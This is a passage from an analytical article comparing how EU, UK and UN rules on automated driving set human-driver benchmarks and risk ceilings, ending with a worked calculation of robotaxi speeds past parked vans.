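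The regulation does give an indicative standard for total risk in a footnote, one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data. Manufacturers may use other methods if they can show that the risk is reasonable. The supervised Teslas fall outside this regulation because a human is driving. RDW compares their approval with the approvals of BMW and Ford systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

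### Human benchmarks in British and UN rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, written to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. The government must first consult road users, safety groups and industry. It planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The act makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, whereas the human driver remains responsible when supervising a system.

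"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than average driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also implies a trade-off between time and safety, since careful drivers don't drive everywhere at walking pace. But careful people disagree about how fast to pass a parked van, and the act doesn't specify whether they should do so at 30 or 40 km/h.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, is more precise. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and it sets minimum gaps to the car ahead, such as 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. No manufacturer or passenger can shorten that gap to save time. The regulation also models how a careful driver responds when another car cuts in, with a 0.75-second delay before hard braking. This benchmark covers a driver's reactions but not the caution a driver shows before anything has happened, which Waymo's defence after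 the Santa Monica collision also left out.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general. According to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026), the draft approved in January 2026 replaces detailed hardware requirements with a *safety case*, a documented argument by the manufacturer that the system is safe enough. EVXL expected a formal vote that June and credits the draft with making the Dutch approval of Tesla's system possible. That seems doubtful, since the RDW approved driver assistance and the draft covers cars that drive themselves. A safety case suits software that nobody can check line by line, but it lets each manufacturer propose its own balance between trip time and harm, and the regulator judges only whether the result is acceptable.

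| Rule | Occupants against people outside | Trip time against safety |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Human benchmark |
| German Road Traffic Act | No weighting by personal characteristics | Ordinary traffic rules |
| European Commission's expert group | Human benchmark for each group | Open below the benchmark |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Outside lives not ranked below inside lives | Indicative ceiling on deaths per hour |
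| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Open | Careful and competent human benchmark |
| UN Regulation 157 | Open | Fixed minimum gaps; human benchmark for reactions |
| Draft UN regulation | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case |

Even the EU's numerical ceiling leaves a manufacturer a lot of room. If each of the 3,067 robotaxis in the parked-van example operates ten hours a day, the fleet runs for about 11 million hours a year. The ceiling of one death per 10 million hours would then allow slightly more than one death a year. Passing every van at 50 km/h instead of 30 causes between one death in nine years and one in a year and a half, depending on the injury curve, which is between a tenth and three fifths of the allowance. If the fleet is safe enough elsewhere, it can pass the vans at 50 km/h and still meet the standard, even though the added harm outweighs the time saved under the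 official American values of time and life.
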